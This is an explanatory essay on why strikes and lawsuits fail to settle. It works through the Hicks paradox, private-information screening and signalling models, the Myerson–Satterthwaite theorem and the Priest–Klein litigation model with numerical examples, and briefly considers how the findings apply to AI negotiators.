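# Private information and bargaining breakdowns: evidence from strikes, lawsuits and laboratories, and how far it applies to AI negotiators

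## Why strikes and trials are hard to explain

Strikes and trials are expensive ways to end a disagreement. In a strike, workers stop work together to win better terms; they lose pay and the firm loses output. In a civil trial, a court decides how much a defendant owes a plaintiff (the person who brought the claim), and both sides pay for lawyers and preparation. A union and a firm can instead sign a contract without a strike, and the parties to a lawsuit can settle, meaning the defendant pays an agreed sum and the plaintiff drops the claim. Economists have tried since the early twentieth century to explain why disagreements sometimes lead to a strike or trial when the two sides could have settled without one.

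This difficulty is called the Hicks paradox, after the British economist John Hicks. Suppose a union and a firm can both foresee that a six-week strike will end in a raise of 4 percent. They could sign for 4 percent today and keep six weeks of wages and output. Tournadre and Villeval (2001), in *Learning from Strike*, state that a strike can never be Pareto-optimal ex ante, meaning that before it begins, some agreement would always leave one side better off and the other no worse off.

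Marginal Revolution's *Why are there strikes?* (2007), a post on an economics blog, quotes a well-known passage in which the economist John Kennan explains why his field had no accepted theory of strikes. If a theory correctly predicted a strike and its result, the parties could agree to that result in advance and skip the strike, which would make the prediction wrong.

### Hicks's own account

Hicks (1932), in *The Theory of Wages*, began with an employer who must choose between paying a higher wage and losing money in a strike. For every length of strike, there is a highest wage the employer would pay to avoid it. This wage rises with the length of the strike, until it would leave no profit and the employer would rather close. The workers choose between losing pay now and earning less later, so for every wage there is a longest time they would stay on strike rather than accept less.

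The employer's concession curve and the union's resistance curve cross at a single wage, the highest that skilful negotiators can get. The employer would refuse a higher demand, because the union would not strike for it long enough to cost the employer more than the higher wage would. The employer would accept a lower demand, but the negotiators would then have served their members badly. After two weeks on strike, a union is less able to last another five weeks than it was at the start, and the employer cannot recover what those two weeks cost. The wage on offer therefore tends to fall as the strike goes on, unless trade picks up or the union turns out to have reserves that nobody knew about.

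Two sides that knew the curves would have no reason to strike. Hicks concluded that "the majority of actual strikes are doubtless the result of faulty negotiation". Union leaders do not know how much the employer will concede, so they start with high demands and pretend they cannot move from them. If they believe their members can hold out longer than the employer thinks possible, the talks deadlock. Hicks's remedy was regular joint meetings of employers and union leaders, because "adequate knowledge will always make a settlement possible".

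He allowed exceptions, which are a bigger problem than he suggested. A union that never strikes may lose the ability to organise a strike, so able leaders will call one now and then to keep the threat credible. Leaders may also know they have the best terms available but fail to persuade their members. Knowing more about the employer's position would not prevent the first kind of strike, and it would help prevent the second only if the information reached the members and they believed it.

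Arthur Pigou and Frederik Zeuthen worked on this before Hicks, as Flatau (2002) points out in *Hicks's The Theory Of Wages*. In 1905, Pigou derived a range of possible wage bargains from the costs of industrial action and each side's expectations of it. In 1930, Zeuthen described two sides conceding step by step as each weighed the risk of a conflict. Flatau thinks economists have given Hicks's version a little too much credit, but it was the one that shaped strike models into the 1970s.

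One of those later models, proposed by Orley Ashenfelter and George Johnson in 1969, shows how hard the paradox is to escape. In the model, union members start out expecting higher wages than their leaders can win, and a strike lowers their expectations until the leaders can safely sign. The model made testable predictions, for instance that strikes become rarer when unemployment is high. But *Why Are There Strikes?* (Chun, Schaller and Skaperdas, 2020) observes that it sidesteps the paradox, because only the firm behaves optimally. The workers follow a fixed rule, and the model doesn't explain why they fail to foresee their later concession and make it on the first day.

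### One dispute in numbers

The arithmetic is easier to see in a lawsuit than in a strike. Suppose a claim is worth 100, a trial would cost each side 10 whether it wins or loses, and both sides expect the plaintiff to win half the time.

Suppose the plaintiff can expect to win 50 on average at trial, and each side would pay 10 in costs. The plaintiff does better by settling for anything above 40 and the defendant by paying anything below 60, so any settlement between those amounts is better for both than a trial. *Settlement Out of Court*, Danzon and Lillard's study of medical malpractice claims, gives the general rule, taken from earlier theorists: the defendant's maximum offer is the expected award plus litigation costs, and the plaintiff's minimum is the expected award minus litigation costs.

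The payments from 40 to 60 are the *settlement range*, the set of agreements that both sides prefer to a breakdown. A *breakdown* is a costly failure to agree even though some agreement would have left both sides better off. Breakdowns include strikes, trials, impasses and long delays.

The range is 20 wide because the two sides together would save 20 by staying out of court. Only costs they can still avoid count towards this saving. Daughety and Reinganum (2012) point out in *Settlement*, a survey of the economic models, that a growing part of a trial's cost is sunk as the trial proceeds. If each side in the example had already spent 4 of its 10, the range would shrink to 44 to 56.

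Within that range, the plaintiff wants 60 and the defendant wants 40, so they can still quarrel over the 20 in between. Under *complete information*, where each side knows what every agreement is worth to both, theory predicts that they will settle without delay. Tracy (1986), in *An Empirical Test of an Asymmetric Information Model of Strikes*, summarises the result on which much of the later work rests, from a 1982 paper by Ariel Rubinstein. Two people take turns proposing how to divide a pie of known size. Each knows the other's preferences, and both would rather eat sooner than later. Rubinstein proved that they agree on the first proposal, even though the rules let them haggle forever. Each can work out where the haggling would lead, so neither gains by delaying.

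### Three things that "uncertainty" can mean

If bargainers with complete information agree immediately, uncertainty is the obvious explanation when agreement fails. But economists use "uncertainty" for several different situations, and one of them does not hinder settlement.

*Shared uncertainty* is doubt about the outcome that both sides have in equal measure and judge alike. The example is already full of it. Nobody knows who will win, and the plaintiff could leave court with 90 or be 10 out of pocket. The range is still 40 to 60. More doubt of the same kind changes nothing: if a winning plaintiff might receive either 60 or 140 with equal chance, the average award is what it was before, and so is the range. Shared news can move the range without closing it. If a new ruling persuades both sides that the plaintiff will win 70 percent of the time, the range becomes 60 to 80 and is exactly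 as wide as before. (All this assumes that each side values a gamble at its average. People who dislike risk have even more reason to settle, while people who like it enough may prefer to take their chances in court.)

*Divergent estimates* are different forecasts of the same outcome, held by the two sides. These can destroy the range, or at least the parties' view of it:

| Plaintiff's forecast of a plaintiff win | Defendant's forecast of a plaintiff win | Plaintiff accepts at least | Defendant pays at most | Payments both would accept |
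| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 40 | 60 | 40 to 60 |
| 70% | 70% | 60 | 80 | 60 to 80 |
| 60% | 50% | 50 | 60 | 50 to 60 |
| 70% | 40% | 60 | 50 | none |

With these stakes and costs, the plaintiff can rate its chance of winning up to 20 percentage points higher than the defendant does, and some payment will still suit both. If the gap is larger, they go to court, each expecting to do better there, and at least one of them is wrong. If the plaintiff's true chance was 50 percent, any payment from 40 to 60 would have been at least as good for both as a trial, so the trial was a breakdown in the full sense. When both sides are pessimistic about their own chances, they have more room to settle than two parties who agree.

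*Private information* is a fact relevant to the bargain that only one side knows. Suppose the defendant has an internal memo that the plaintiff has never seen. The plaintiff will win 80 percent of the time if the memo is damning and 20 percent of the time if it is harmless. The plaintiff thinks the two are equally likely, so still expects to win half the time and wants at least 40 to settle. If the memo is in fact harmless, the defendant expects a trial to cost 30 on average, 20 in damages and 10 in costs, and refuses to pay more than that. The two sides therefore fail to settle, even though a plaintiff who had read the memo would have accepted any payment above 10. Telling the plaintiff that the memo is harmless would not solve the problem, because a defendant with a damning memo would say the same.

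The distinction also applies to strikes. A firm's profits depend partly on the whole economy and partly on its own affairs. Tracy sees no reason to think that managers forecast the economy better than unions do, so uncertainty about a coming recession is largely shared, and a union would have little reason to endure a strike to learn the firm's opinion of it. But managers are likely to know more than the union about the firm's own orders, so a union might endure a strike to learn about those.

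Private information and divergent estimates are easy to confuse. The defendant with the harmless memo also has a different forecast from the plaintiff, and Chun and colleagues warn that an outside observer may struggle to tell whether two sides differ because one has seen something or because they read the same facts differently. A barrier caused by private information disappears once the hidden fact is common knowledge, whereas Daughety and Reinganum (2005), in *Economic Theories of Settlement Bargaining*, describe purely divergent estimates as differences that would remain even if both sides knew everything. Hicks treated the two as one problem, blaming strikes on both a "divergence of estimates" and one side's ignorance of the other's dispositions. His confidence in adequate knowledge fits ignorance much better than it fits divergent estimates.

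### Three ways to measure a breakdown

Testing a claim such as "less uncertainty means fewer strikes" requires a measure. The simplest is incidence, the share of negotiations that end in a strike or of lawsuits that end in a trial. Another is duration. *Strategic Bargaining Models and Interpretation of Strike Data* (Kennan and Wilson, 1989) compares theories by their predictions about incidence, duration and settlement rates, which measure how quickly ongoing strikes end.

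The incidence and duration of strikes can move in opposite directions. If 100 contract negotiations produce ten strikes of 30 days each in one year, and another 100 produce twenty strikes of 10 days each the next, incidence doubles but the total days lost fall from 300 to 200. The average length of a strike falls from 30 days to 10. Tracy instead averages over all negotiations, counting a peaceful settlement as zero days, and that average falls only from 3 days to 2.

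The parties' joint welfare depends on how much value a breakdown destroys. In the lawsuit example, a trial destroys 20 whoever wins, while the 100 that may change hands is only a transfer between the two sides. Daughety and Reinganum therefore calculate the expected loss as the probability of trial multiplied by the combined court costs. Higher costs can make breakdowns rarer and still increase the total loss. If trial costs in the example doubled and the number of trials fell by a third, the parties would together lose a third more than before. The value lost also varies between strikes, since a day on strike at one firm may cost many times what it costs at another.

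The figure of 20 also leaves out the effects on people outside the dispute, who may benefit from a trial that is wasteful for the two parties. Daughety and Reinganum note in their 2012 survey that trials build up case law, and that the prospect of a trial can make people more careful before any dispute arises.

### Three explanations, and why they matter for AI negotiators

There are three main explanations for breakdowns. The first is private information. One side knows something that the other needs to know but cannot prove it just by saying so, and a strike or trial reveals it credibly, in ways that screening and signalling models describe. The second is misjudgement. The two sides forecast the outcome so differently that no payment looks better to both than a fight, as in the Priest–Klein model of litigation. The third is that parties with nothing left to learn about each other may still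 fight over the division. Fernandez and Glazer (1991), in *Striking for a Bargain Between Two Completely Informed Agents*, proved that this can happen between a fully rational union and firm when the union can decide in each period whether to strike.

The same puzzle arises in war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, argues that under very broad conditions, states have some settlement that both would prefer to a war. Fearon thinks two mechanisms can explain why rational states still fight. One is that states have private information about their strength and resolve and an incentive to misrepresent it.

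The same question now arises for AI negotiators, which are AI systems, today usually language models, that make and accept offers on their own or for a person or firm. Hicks wanted employers and union leaders to meet often because people learn about each other slowly. The designers of an AI negotiator decide much of the information it starts with, and they could have two systems exchange verified facts before the first offer. If private information causes most breakdowns, that exchange should prevent many of them. It would help less if the systems interpreted the same facts differently, and perhaps not at all if they understood each other perfectly but each still demanded more than half.

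## The view that breakdowns come from what one side knows and the other does not

John Kennan objected that if a theory could predict the result of a strike, the two sides could agree to that result on the first day. Private information prevents this. Suppose everyone accepts a theory in which a firm with poor sales sits through a long strike and then pays a low wage, while a firm with good sales pays a high wage at once. The union still does not know which contract to sign, because either kind of firm would claim poor sales. Cramton and Tracy (2002), in *Unions, Bargaining and Strikes*, treat the strike as the way the union finds out. A day without output costs a prosperous firm more than a struggling one, so enduring a strike is evidence of poor sales that the firm could not give by talking.

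The view also appeals to economists because it doesn't require anyone to be irrational. Daughety and Reinganum use this point to argue against explanations in which the two sides simply forecast differently. If each side knows the other's forecast and knows the other is rational, each should suspect that it has missed something and revise its own forecast. Two people who refuse to revise can together lose money for certain. Suppose one person gives a Republican a 5/8 chance of winning an election and another gives the Democrat a 3/4 chance. A bookmaker can offer the first a bet that pays $3 if the Republican wins and costs $5 otherwise, and the second a bet that pays $2 if the Democrat wins and costs $6 otherwise. Each bet looks fair to the person taking it, and the bookmaker makes $3 whoever wins. Rational people who go on disagreeing must therefore have different information. Actual litigants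 may not be that rational, but the argument helps explain why most later models of settlement start from private information.

### Strikes as a test of the firm's profits

Card (1988), in *Strikes and Wages*, sets out a model simple enough to solve by hand. The firm knows the value of each worker's output over the life of a contract, while the union knows only the range it lies in and considers every value in that range equally likely. During a strike, the firm produces nothing and the workers earn an outside wage. Even the lowest possible output is worth more than the outside wage, so a strike is always wasteful. The union makes one take-it-or-leave-it wage demand, and if the firm refuses, the strike lasts for the whole contract period.

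Suppose output is worth 100 on average and could be anything from 87.5 to 112.5, and the outside wage is 70. Every firm would accept a demand of 87.5. If the union asks for 1 more, it gains 1 from each firm that still accepts, but about 4 percent of firms (1 point in a range of 25) will now refuse, and each refusal costs the union the difference between the wage and 70. At 87.5 that expected loss is 4 percent of 17.5, or 0.7, so the union gains by asking for more. At 91.25 it no longer does, because 85 percent of firms still accept and the expected gain and loss from asking for 1 more are both 0.85. Firms with output worth less than 91.25 refuse, and they make up 3.75 of the 25 points, so the probability of a strike is 15 percent.

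The general formula takes only a few more lines. Write m for average output, g for the gap between average output and the outside wage as a share of m, and d for the distance from the average to either end of the range, also as a share of m. Output then runs from m(1 − d) to m(1 + d), and the outside wage is m(1 − g). The union wants to maximise its gain over the outside wage multiplied by the chance that the firm accepts:

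(w − m(1 − g)) × (m(1 + d) − w) / (2dm)

This product is zero when w equals the outside wage and again when w equals the highest possible output, and it peaks halfway between them, at w = m(1 + (d − g)/2). The best demand lies m(3d − g)/2 above the bottom of the range. Dividing by the width of the range, 2dm, gives

probability of a strike = 3/4 − g/(4d)

With g = 0.3 and d = 0.125, this is again 15 percent. The formula holds only if d is greater than g/3; otherwise the union does best with the safe demand and there are no strikes. In the example, narrowing the range to 90–110 would end strikes, while widening it to 85–115 would raise their probability to 25 percent. Increasing the outside wage from 70 to 75 would also raise the probability to 25 percent, because the union would lose less from a refusal and so would demand more.

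The strikes reduce the two sides' combined income. Demanding 91.25 instead of 87.5 raises the union members' average income by about 0.6 but lowers the firm's average profit by about 3.5. The difference of 2.9 is lost output. The union strikes anyway because it has no other way to tell whether a firm that refuses its demand can afford to meet it.

Real strikes rarely last a whole contract period. Card gets shorter strikes by assuming that workers dislike risk. The union then offers a menu of wages, high for a firm that settles at once and lower for firms that wait. A firm with output worth 110 loses too much in a strike to wait for a small wage cut. A firm with output worth 87.5 would lose money at the immediate wage, which is about 88.4 in the example, so it waits. Longer strikes therefore end in lower wages, a relation known as the *concession schedule*. With fairly strong risk aversion,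 the schedule is so flat that the longest strike, which takes up half the contract period, lowers the wage by only about 1 percent.

The paper calls this a signalling model because the firm reveals its position by enduring the strike. Daughety and Reinganum would call it *screening*, in which the uninformed side makes a demand that only some types of opponent will accept, so the response reveals the opponent's type. They use *signalling* only for models in which the informed side moves first.

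### Unions that can change their minds

The simple model's weakness is that it requires the union to stand by its threat. Once a firm has refused 91.25, the union knows that the firm's output is worth between 87.5 and 91.25, and would do better to drop its demand to 87.5 than to strike for the whole period. A prosperous firm that expected the union to back down would refuse the first demand too.

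In Tracy's model, strikes still occur when the union can lower its demand. The union can make demands for up to a fixed number of rounds, and each round of delay costs both sides money. After each refusal, the union rules out the higher levels of profit and demands less. The firm expects this and accepts once waiting would cost it more than a lower wage later would save. Greater uncertainty about profits still raises both the probability of a strike and its expected length, while larger total gains to share lower both. Spier (1992), in *The Dynamics of Pretrial Negotiation*, finds something similar in lawsuits with repeated offers. Many cases settle just before the trial date and many others go to court, even as the time between offers shrinks towards zero.

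In Cramton and Tracy's model, both sides can make offers and take as long as they like to reply. A firm accepts the union's first offer if its workers are worth more to it than some cut-off. Otherwise it waits, and then offers a wage that the union accepts. The further the workers' value is below the cut-off, the longer the firm waits. Greater uncertainty again means more and longer disputes, which here include holdouts, in which workers stay on the job under the expired contract. As uncertainty disappears, the length of disputes approaches zero, but the share of negotiations with a dispute approaches one half and never falls below it. In Card's model, that share never rises above one half, and it reaches zero while some uncertainty remains. Better information saves value in both models, but counting only the number of disputes could miss most of the saving in Cramton and Tracy's.

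### Screening in lawsuits

Bebchuk (1984), in *Litigation and Settlement under Imperfect Information*, had already used private information to explain why lawsuits fail to settle. In that model, the defendant knows how likely it is to be found liable and the plaintiff does not. As in the earlier example, damages are 100 and a trial costs each side 10. The plaintiff's chance of winning is now either 0.7 or 0.3, both equally likely, and only the defendant knows which. The plaintiff makes one demand, and if the defendant refuses, they go to trial.

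A defendant facing a 0.7 chance of losing expects a trial to cost 80, so it will pay up to 80. A defendant facing a 0.3 chance will pay up to 40. The plaintiff has two sensible demands:

- If it demands 40, both kinds of defendant pay, and it receives 40.
- If it demands 80, the defendant with the weak case pays 80. The defendant with the strong case refuses, and the plaintiff nets 20 on average from the trial (30 in damages less 10 in costs). The overall average is 50.

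The plaintiff demands 80, and half the cases go to trial, wasting 20 each. The plaintiff could have settled those cases for 40 each if it had known which they were.

If the two possible chances are closer together, at 0.55 and 0.45, the high demand is 65. The defendant with the weaker case pays it. The other refuses, and the plaintiff nets 35 from the trial, so the high demand still brings in 50 on average. But the safe demand has risen to 55, so the plaintiff makes the safe demand and no case goes to trial, even though the defendant still knows something the plaintiff does not.

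The change comes at chances of 0.6 and 0.4, where the safe demand is also worth 50. Trials stop once both chances are between 0.4 and 0.6. Daughety and Reinganum show that, in general, the bold demand is worth more than the safe one only if the other side will accept it with a probability greater than K/(D + K), where K is the two sides' combined trial costs and D is the difference between the two expected awards. With even odds, D must be larger than K. Similarly, if the plaintiff thinks every chance within a range is equally likely, every case settles when the range of expected awards is narrower than the combined costs.

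Because of the threshold, better information reduces trials unevenly. Moving the chances from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.62 and 0.38 prevents no trials, but moving them further to 0.59 and 0.41 prevents all of them.

### When the informed side makes the demand

In *Settlement, Litigation, and the Allocation of Litigation Costs* (Reinganum and Wilde, 1986), the informed side moves first. The plaintiff, who knows the true damage, proposes a settlement amount to a defendant who does not know it. Suppose the defendant is certainly liable and the damage is either 70 or 30, again with equal odds and costs of 10 for each side.

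A defendant that knew the damage would pay up to 80 if it was 70 and up to 40 if it was 30. If the defendant accepted every demand of 80, a plaintiff with damage of 30 would also demand 80, so the defendant has to refuse high demands often enough to make bluffing unprofitable. If it refuses two-thirds of the time, a bluffer receives 80 with probability 1/3 and nets 20 at trial with probability 2/3. That averages 40, the same as the bluffer would get by honestly demanding 40. A plaintiff with damage of 70 still does better to demand 80, because it nets 60 at trial if the defendant refuses. Demands are therefore honest, and the defendant can infer the damage from them. But it must still refuse some demands of 80 to deter bluffing, and as a result a third of all cases go to trial.

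The defendant refuses the high demand with probability D/(D + K). This falls smoothly as D shrinks and reaches zero only when the private information has gone. With the same awards and costs, the two models give quite different numbers of trials:

| The two possible expected awards | Cases tried when the uninformed side makes the demand | Cases tried when the informed side makes the demand |
| --- | --- | --- |
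| 70 or 30 | 50% | 33% |
| 65 or 35 | 50% | 30% |
| 55 or 45 | none | 17% |
| 51 or 49 | none | 5% |

Signalling models usually have several equilibria, or sets of strategies that neither side can gain by abandoning alone. In some, every plaintiff makes the same demand, so the demand reveals nothing. The figures in the last column depend on choosing one equilibrium, which Daughety and Reinganum defend partly on technical grounds and partly because it wastes the least.

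Who loses from the secret also depends on who makes the demand. When the uninformed plaintiff makes it, it averages 50 instead of the 60 it would get if it knew the defendant's case. When the informed plaintiff makes it, the plaintiff with damage of 70 averages about 67 instead of 80. That plaintiff would gladly hand over proof if it had any, but some information is too "soft" to verify at a reasonable cost, as Daughety and Reinganum (2014) point out in *Settlement and Trial*. Others, such as the defendant with the damning memo, have proof and prefer to hide it. Daughety and Reinganum describe a 1989 model by Joel Sobel in which the law forces the defendant to disclose what it knows after the plaintiff has refused a first offer. In this model, disclosure always makes trials less likely, the plaintiff better off and the defendant worse off. If both sides had to disclose everything before bargaining,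 they would always settle.

### When no procedure can prevent the loss

In all these models somebody makes aggressive demands, which suggests that a gentler procedure might avoid the waste. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that in one important setting no procedure can. A seller owns a single object that a buyer may want. Each knows what the object is worth to them but not what it is worth to the other. The theorem requires that:

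- the two values are independent, so that knowing one reveals nothing about the other;
- each value can fall anywhere in its range, with no gaps, and the two ranges overlap, so that it is uncertain whether trade is worthwhile at all;
- both traders are risk neutral, meaning they value a gamble at its average;
- either trader can stay out if they expect to lose by taking part, and no outsider adds money.

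Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure leads to a sale whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does. The proof covers all procedures at once because a mediator could replace any of them by asking both traders privately for their values and then doing what each would have done. If honest answers to such a mediator cannot always produce the right trades, neither can the original procedure.

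They cannot because it would cost too much to remove each side's reason to lie. A buyer who names a lower value hopes for a lower price, and a seller who names a higher value hopes for a higher one. A mediator could remove both temptations by charging the buyer the seller's value and paying the seller the buyer's value, since neither could then get a better price by lying. But each trader would receive the whole gain from the trade, and the mediator would have to supply that amount every time. If both values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, the mediator would pay an average of about 17 per pair of traders, which equals the average gain from trade between them. The theorem shows that there is no cheaper way to get every worthwhile trade.

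The best that traders can do in this example is to trade whenever the buyer's value is at least 25 higher than the seller's. A simple game achieves this. Both name a price at the same time and, if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. A seller with a value of 40 asks for about 52 and a buyer with a value of 60 offers about 48, so they miss a trade worth 20. About 44 percent of worthwhile trades fail in this way, but most of those were worth little, and the traders still capture about 84 percent of the possible gains.

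McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, shows more generally that private information need not destroy more than half of the possible gains if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. The theorem's conditions are also easy to break. If the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, with nothing in between, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that fully efficient trade is possible when the traders are risk-averse enough, or when their wealth has a large enough effect on how much they value the object.

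Strikes and lawsuits do not fit the theorem's conditions neatly. In Card's model, both sides know they can gain from agreeing. A law that fixed the wage at 80 would prevent every strike, because every firm can afford 80 and every worker prefers it to 70. Strikes happen in the model because the union tries to get more than 80, and the theorem does not imply that they are unavoidable.

Lawsuits violate a different condition, that the two sides' values are independent, because the defendant's secret also determines what the plaintiff would get at trial. This can make some loss unavoidable even though every case is worth settling. Suppose the defendant with the memo has either a 0.8 or a 0.2 chance of losing. If every case is to settle and nobody can prove what the memo contains, both kinds of defendant must pay the same amount, since otherwise they would all claim to be the kind that pays less.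 But the defendant with the harmless memo will pay at most 30, and the plaintiff wants at least 40, so some cases must go to trial under any voluntary procedure. If the chances were 0.65 and 0.35 instead, the plaintiff and both kinds of defendant would accept a fixed payment of 42, and trials would happen only because the plaintiff holds out for 75.

### What the records should show

If private information causes strikes, longer strikes should lead to lower wages, other influences on wages being equal. Card regards this as the most direct implication of the theory, and found no sign of it in Canadian contracts. How much wages should fall as strikes lengthen depends heavily on the model. In the earlier example with risk-averse workers, a strike lasting half the contract cuts the wage by 1 percent. With the same outputs and outside wage, and a firm that earns nothing during a strike, the longest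 strike in Cramton and Tracy's model is about as long but cuts the wage by 9 percent. Failing to find a 1 percent cut in noisy wage data would be weak evidence against the theory, while failing to find a 9 percent cut would be much stronger evidence.

Strikes should also be more common, and in most versions of the models longer, where the union finds the firm's profits harder to judge. Only uncertainty that the firm does not share should matter. Researchers cannot observe what a union does not know, so they have to use substitute measures. Another prediction of the models does not need such measures. With uncertainty held constant, strikes should be rarer where the union and the firm have more to divide, and more common where workers can earn more elsewhere.

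In court, the better-informed side should win more of the cases that reach trial than it would have won across all disputes. If the defendant knows whether the plaintiff's chance of winning is 0.7 or 0.3, and the two are equally common, the plaintiff would win half of all cases if every one went to court. But defendants with weak cases settle, so plaintiffs win only 30 percent of actual trials, whereas the Priest–Klein model predicts a rate near 50 percent. If plaintiffs were the ones who knew their chances, they should win more than half. If they know only the size of their losses, as in Reinganum and Wilde's model, the advantage should appear in the awards, because larger claims would be over-represented at trial. A researcher testing these predictions has to decide beforehand which side knew more, because choosing the informed side afterwards would make the theory fit almost any win rate.

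## The view that both sides misjudge the outcome: the Priest–Klein model

In Bebchuk's model, one side knows the plaintiff's true chance of winning. In an older explanation, trials happen because the two sides estimate that chance differently, and neither needs to know the truth.

### When two forecasts leave no room to settle

William Landes, Richard Posner and John Gould worked out the condition for this in the early 1970s. Let J be the damages at stake, and let Pp and Pd be the chances of a plaintiff win as the plaintiff and the defendant see them. A trial costs the two sides Cp and Cd, and settling costs them Sp and Sd. The plaintiff will take no less than PpJ − Cp + Sp, and the defendant will pay no more than PdJ + Cd − Sd. If the plaintiff's minimum is higher than the defendant's maximum, they go to trial. Writing C and S for the combined costs, this happens when

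Pp − Pd > (C − S)/J

The right-hand side is the saving from settling, as a share of the stakes. With damages of 100, trial costs of 10 each and free settlement, it is 20 percentage points, as in the earlier lawsuit example. If settling cost each side 2, a gap of more than 16 points would cause a trial. With damages of 1,000, the same trial costs and free settlement, a gap of more than 2 points would be enough.

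Klerman and Lee (2025), in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, accept without argument that the two sides go to trial when no payment suits both, but they find the condition's other implication, that the two sides always settle when some payment does suit both, much less obvious. In the screening and signalling models, bargainers often fail to agree on such a payment. They defend the assumption in an earlier paper, Lee and Klerman (2016), *The Priest-Klein hypotheses*. Myerson and Satterthwaite's impossibility theorem requires the two sides' values to be independent, while two forecasts of the same trial tend to be correlated. When values are correlated, a suitable procedure can in principle capture every gain, though it may need an outsider who covers shortfalls and breaks even on average. This shows that efficient bargaining is possible, but it isn't evidence that litigants achieve it.

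### Where the forecasts come from

The condition takes the two forecasts as given. Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, derived them from the facts of the case. Their model places each case on a line that measures how far the defendant's conduct departed from what the law requires. The decision standard is a point on this line, and the plaintiff wins every case on one side of it and loses every case on the other.

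Klerman, Lee and Liu (2018), in *Litigation and Selection with Correlated Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, illustrate this with a traffic accident. The driver is liable if the car was going faster than the speed limit of 30 miles per hour. The court will find out the true speed, so the plaintiff's real chance of winning is either 0 or 100 percent. The plaintiff and the driver have only estimates, based on memory, witnesses and skid marks. In Priest and Klein's model, each estimate equals the true speed plus an error. The two errors are independent and come from the same normal (bell-shaped) distribution with an average of zero.

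Suppose the standard deviation of the errors is 5 miles per hour, so that about two-thirds of estimates fall within 5 miles per hour of the true speed. If the plaintiff's estimate is exactly 30, the true speed is as likely to be above the limit as below it, and the plaintiff forecasts a 50 percent chance of winning. If the driver's estimate is 25, one standard deviation below the limit, the driver puts the plaintiff's chance at 16 percent, which is 34 points lower than the plaintiff's forecast.

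If both estimates are 10 lower, at 20 and 15, the plaintiff and the driver disagree about the speed as much as before. But their forecasts of the plaintiff's chance of winning are now about 2.2 and 0.1 percent, so both expect the plaintiff to lose.

Priest and Klein set the threshold, (C − S)/J, at one third. The gap of 34 points just exceeds it and leads to a trial, while the gap of 2 points leads to a settlement. Cases well above the speed limit also tend to settle, because both sides expect the plaintiff to win. Trials therefore come mainly from close cases, although most close cases settle too. If the driver was going at exactly 30, the chance of a trial is only 22 percent, because both sides must err in their own favor by enough to push the gap past the threshold. The chance is about 15 percent at 35 or 25, about 4 percent at 40 or 20, and less than 1 percent at 45 or 15.

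Klerman and Lee suggest that deriving the two probabilities from a line of facts avoids a problem at the ends of the probability scale. If parties estimated the plaintiff's chance directly, with errors of up to 5 points either way, some plaintiffs with a true chance of 98 percent would put it at 103 percent. Estimates of speed avoid this problem because speeds have no such ceiling.

The threshold of one third has a weaker justification. Priest and Klein took it from the contingency fee, the share of any payment that an American plaintiff's lawyer usually keeps. But as Klerman and Lee point out, under a simple contingency fee the client pays a third whether the case settles or goes to trial. Settling therefore doesn't save the client the fee, and the fee leaves out the defendant's costs. If the fee were the only cost, the threshold would be zero. A plaintiff even slightly more hopeful than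 the defendant would go to court, and half of all cases would end in trial.

### Smaller errors, fewer trials

Better estimates reduce trials in this model because they shrink the band of close cases. Suppose the drivers' speeds are spread evenly between 10 and 40 miles per hour. If every case went to court, plaintiffs would win a third of them. With Priest and Klein's threshold, the results are roughly these:

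| Standard deviation of each side's error | Share of cases that go to trial | Plaintiffs' win rate at trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 mph | 16% | 40% |
| 5 mph | 10% | 48% |
| 1 mph | 2% | 50% |

Once the errors are small, halving them halves the number of trials, and trials disappear only when the errors do. In Bebchuk's model, by contrast, trials stop when private information falls below a threshold above zero.

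The win rate approaches 50 percent as errors shrink. Because the errors are symmetrical, a driver going 2 miles per hour over the limit is as likely to end up in court as one going 2 under. Large errors also bring cases far from the limit to trial, and in this example more of those are below it than above. As errors shrink, nearly all trials involve speeds very close to 30, where cases just above and just below are about equally common, so the spread of speeds elsewhere no longer matters. With zero error there would be no trials and so no win rate, which is why the result is stated for errors approaching zero.

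Priest and Klein supported this with graphs and simulations. Lee and Klerman published the first full proofs 32 years later. They also addressed an oddity in the original model, whose litigants treat every position on the line as equally likely beforehand. If hardly any drivers exceed the limit, a plaintiff whose witnesses suggest a speed of 32 should suspect that the witnesses are wrong, but the model's plaintiff does not. Gelbach (2016), in *The Reduced Form of Litigation Models and the Plaintiff’s Win Rate*, attributes this to a mathematical mistake. Lee and Klerman treat it as a reasonable assumption about people who do not know how cases are distributed, and they prove that the win rate approaches 50 percent whether or not litigants reason this way.

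### Which of the predictions hold

Many readers remember the 1984 article as a claim that plaintiffs win half of all trials. Klerman and Lee distinguish five hypotheses in it:

| Hypothesis | Claim | Status in Priest and Klein's own model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trial selection | Tried cases are not a random sample of disputes | Proved |
| Fifty-percent limit | As errors shrink, the plaintiffs' win rate at trial approaches 50 percent, if both sides have the same amount at stake | Proved |
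| Asymmetric stakes | The side with more at stake wins more than half of trials | Proved for the limit |
| Fifty-percent bias | The win rate at trial is closer to 50 percent than it would be if every dispute were tried | True when errors are small; otherwise depends on the distribution of disputes |
| No inferences | Win rates at trial reveal nothing about the law or the judges | False under plausible assumptions |

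The hypothesis about stakes follows from the width of the settlement range. Suppose a patient sues a doctor for 100, and losing in court would also do 100 worth of damage to the doctor's reputation, while a quiet settlement would not. A trial costs each side 10. If both think the patient has a 10 percent chance of winning, the patient would accept anything above 0 and the doctor would pay up to 30. If both think the chance is 90 percent, the range runs from 80 to 190. It takes a far larger disagreement about the patient's chances to eliminate the second range than the first, so the doctor settles most of the cases where the defence looks weak and fights those where it looks strong.

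A case can go to trial even when both sides expect the same outcome, if the plaintiff has more at stake than the defendant. For example, a patent holder who wins one case may find it easier to sue other infringers. Suppose winning is worth 150 to the patent holder and costs the infringer 100. If both sides are certain that the patent holder will win, the patent holder will accept no less than 140 and the infringer will pay at most 110. That trial is not a breakdown in the sense used here, since no agreement would have left both better off.

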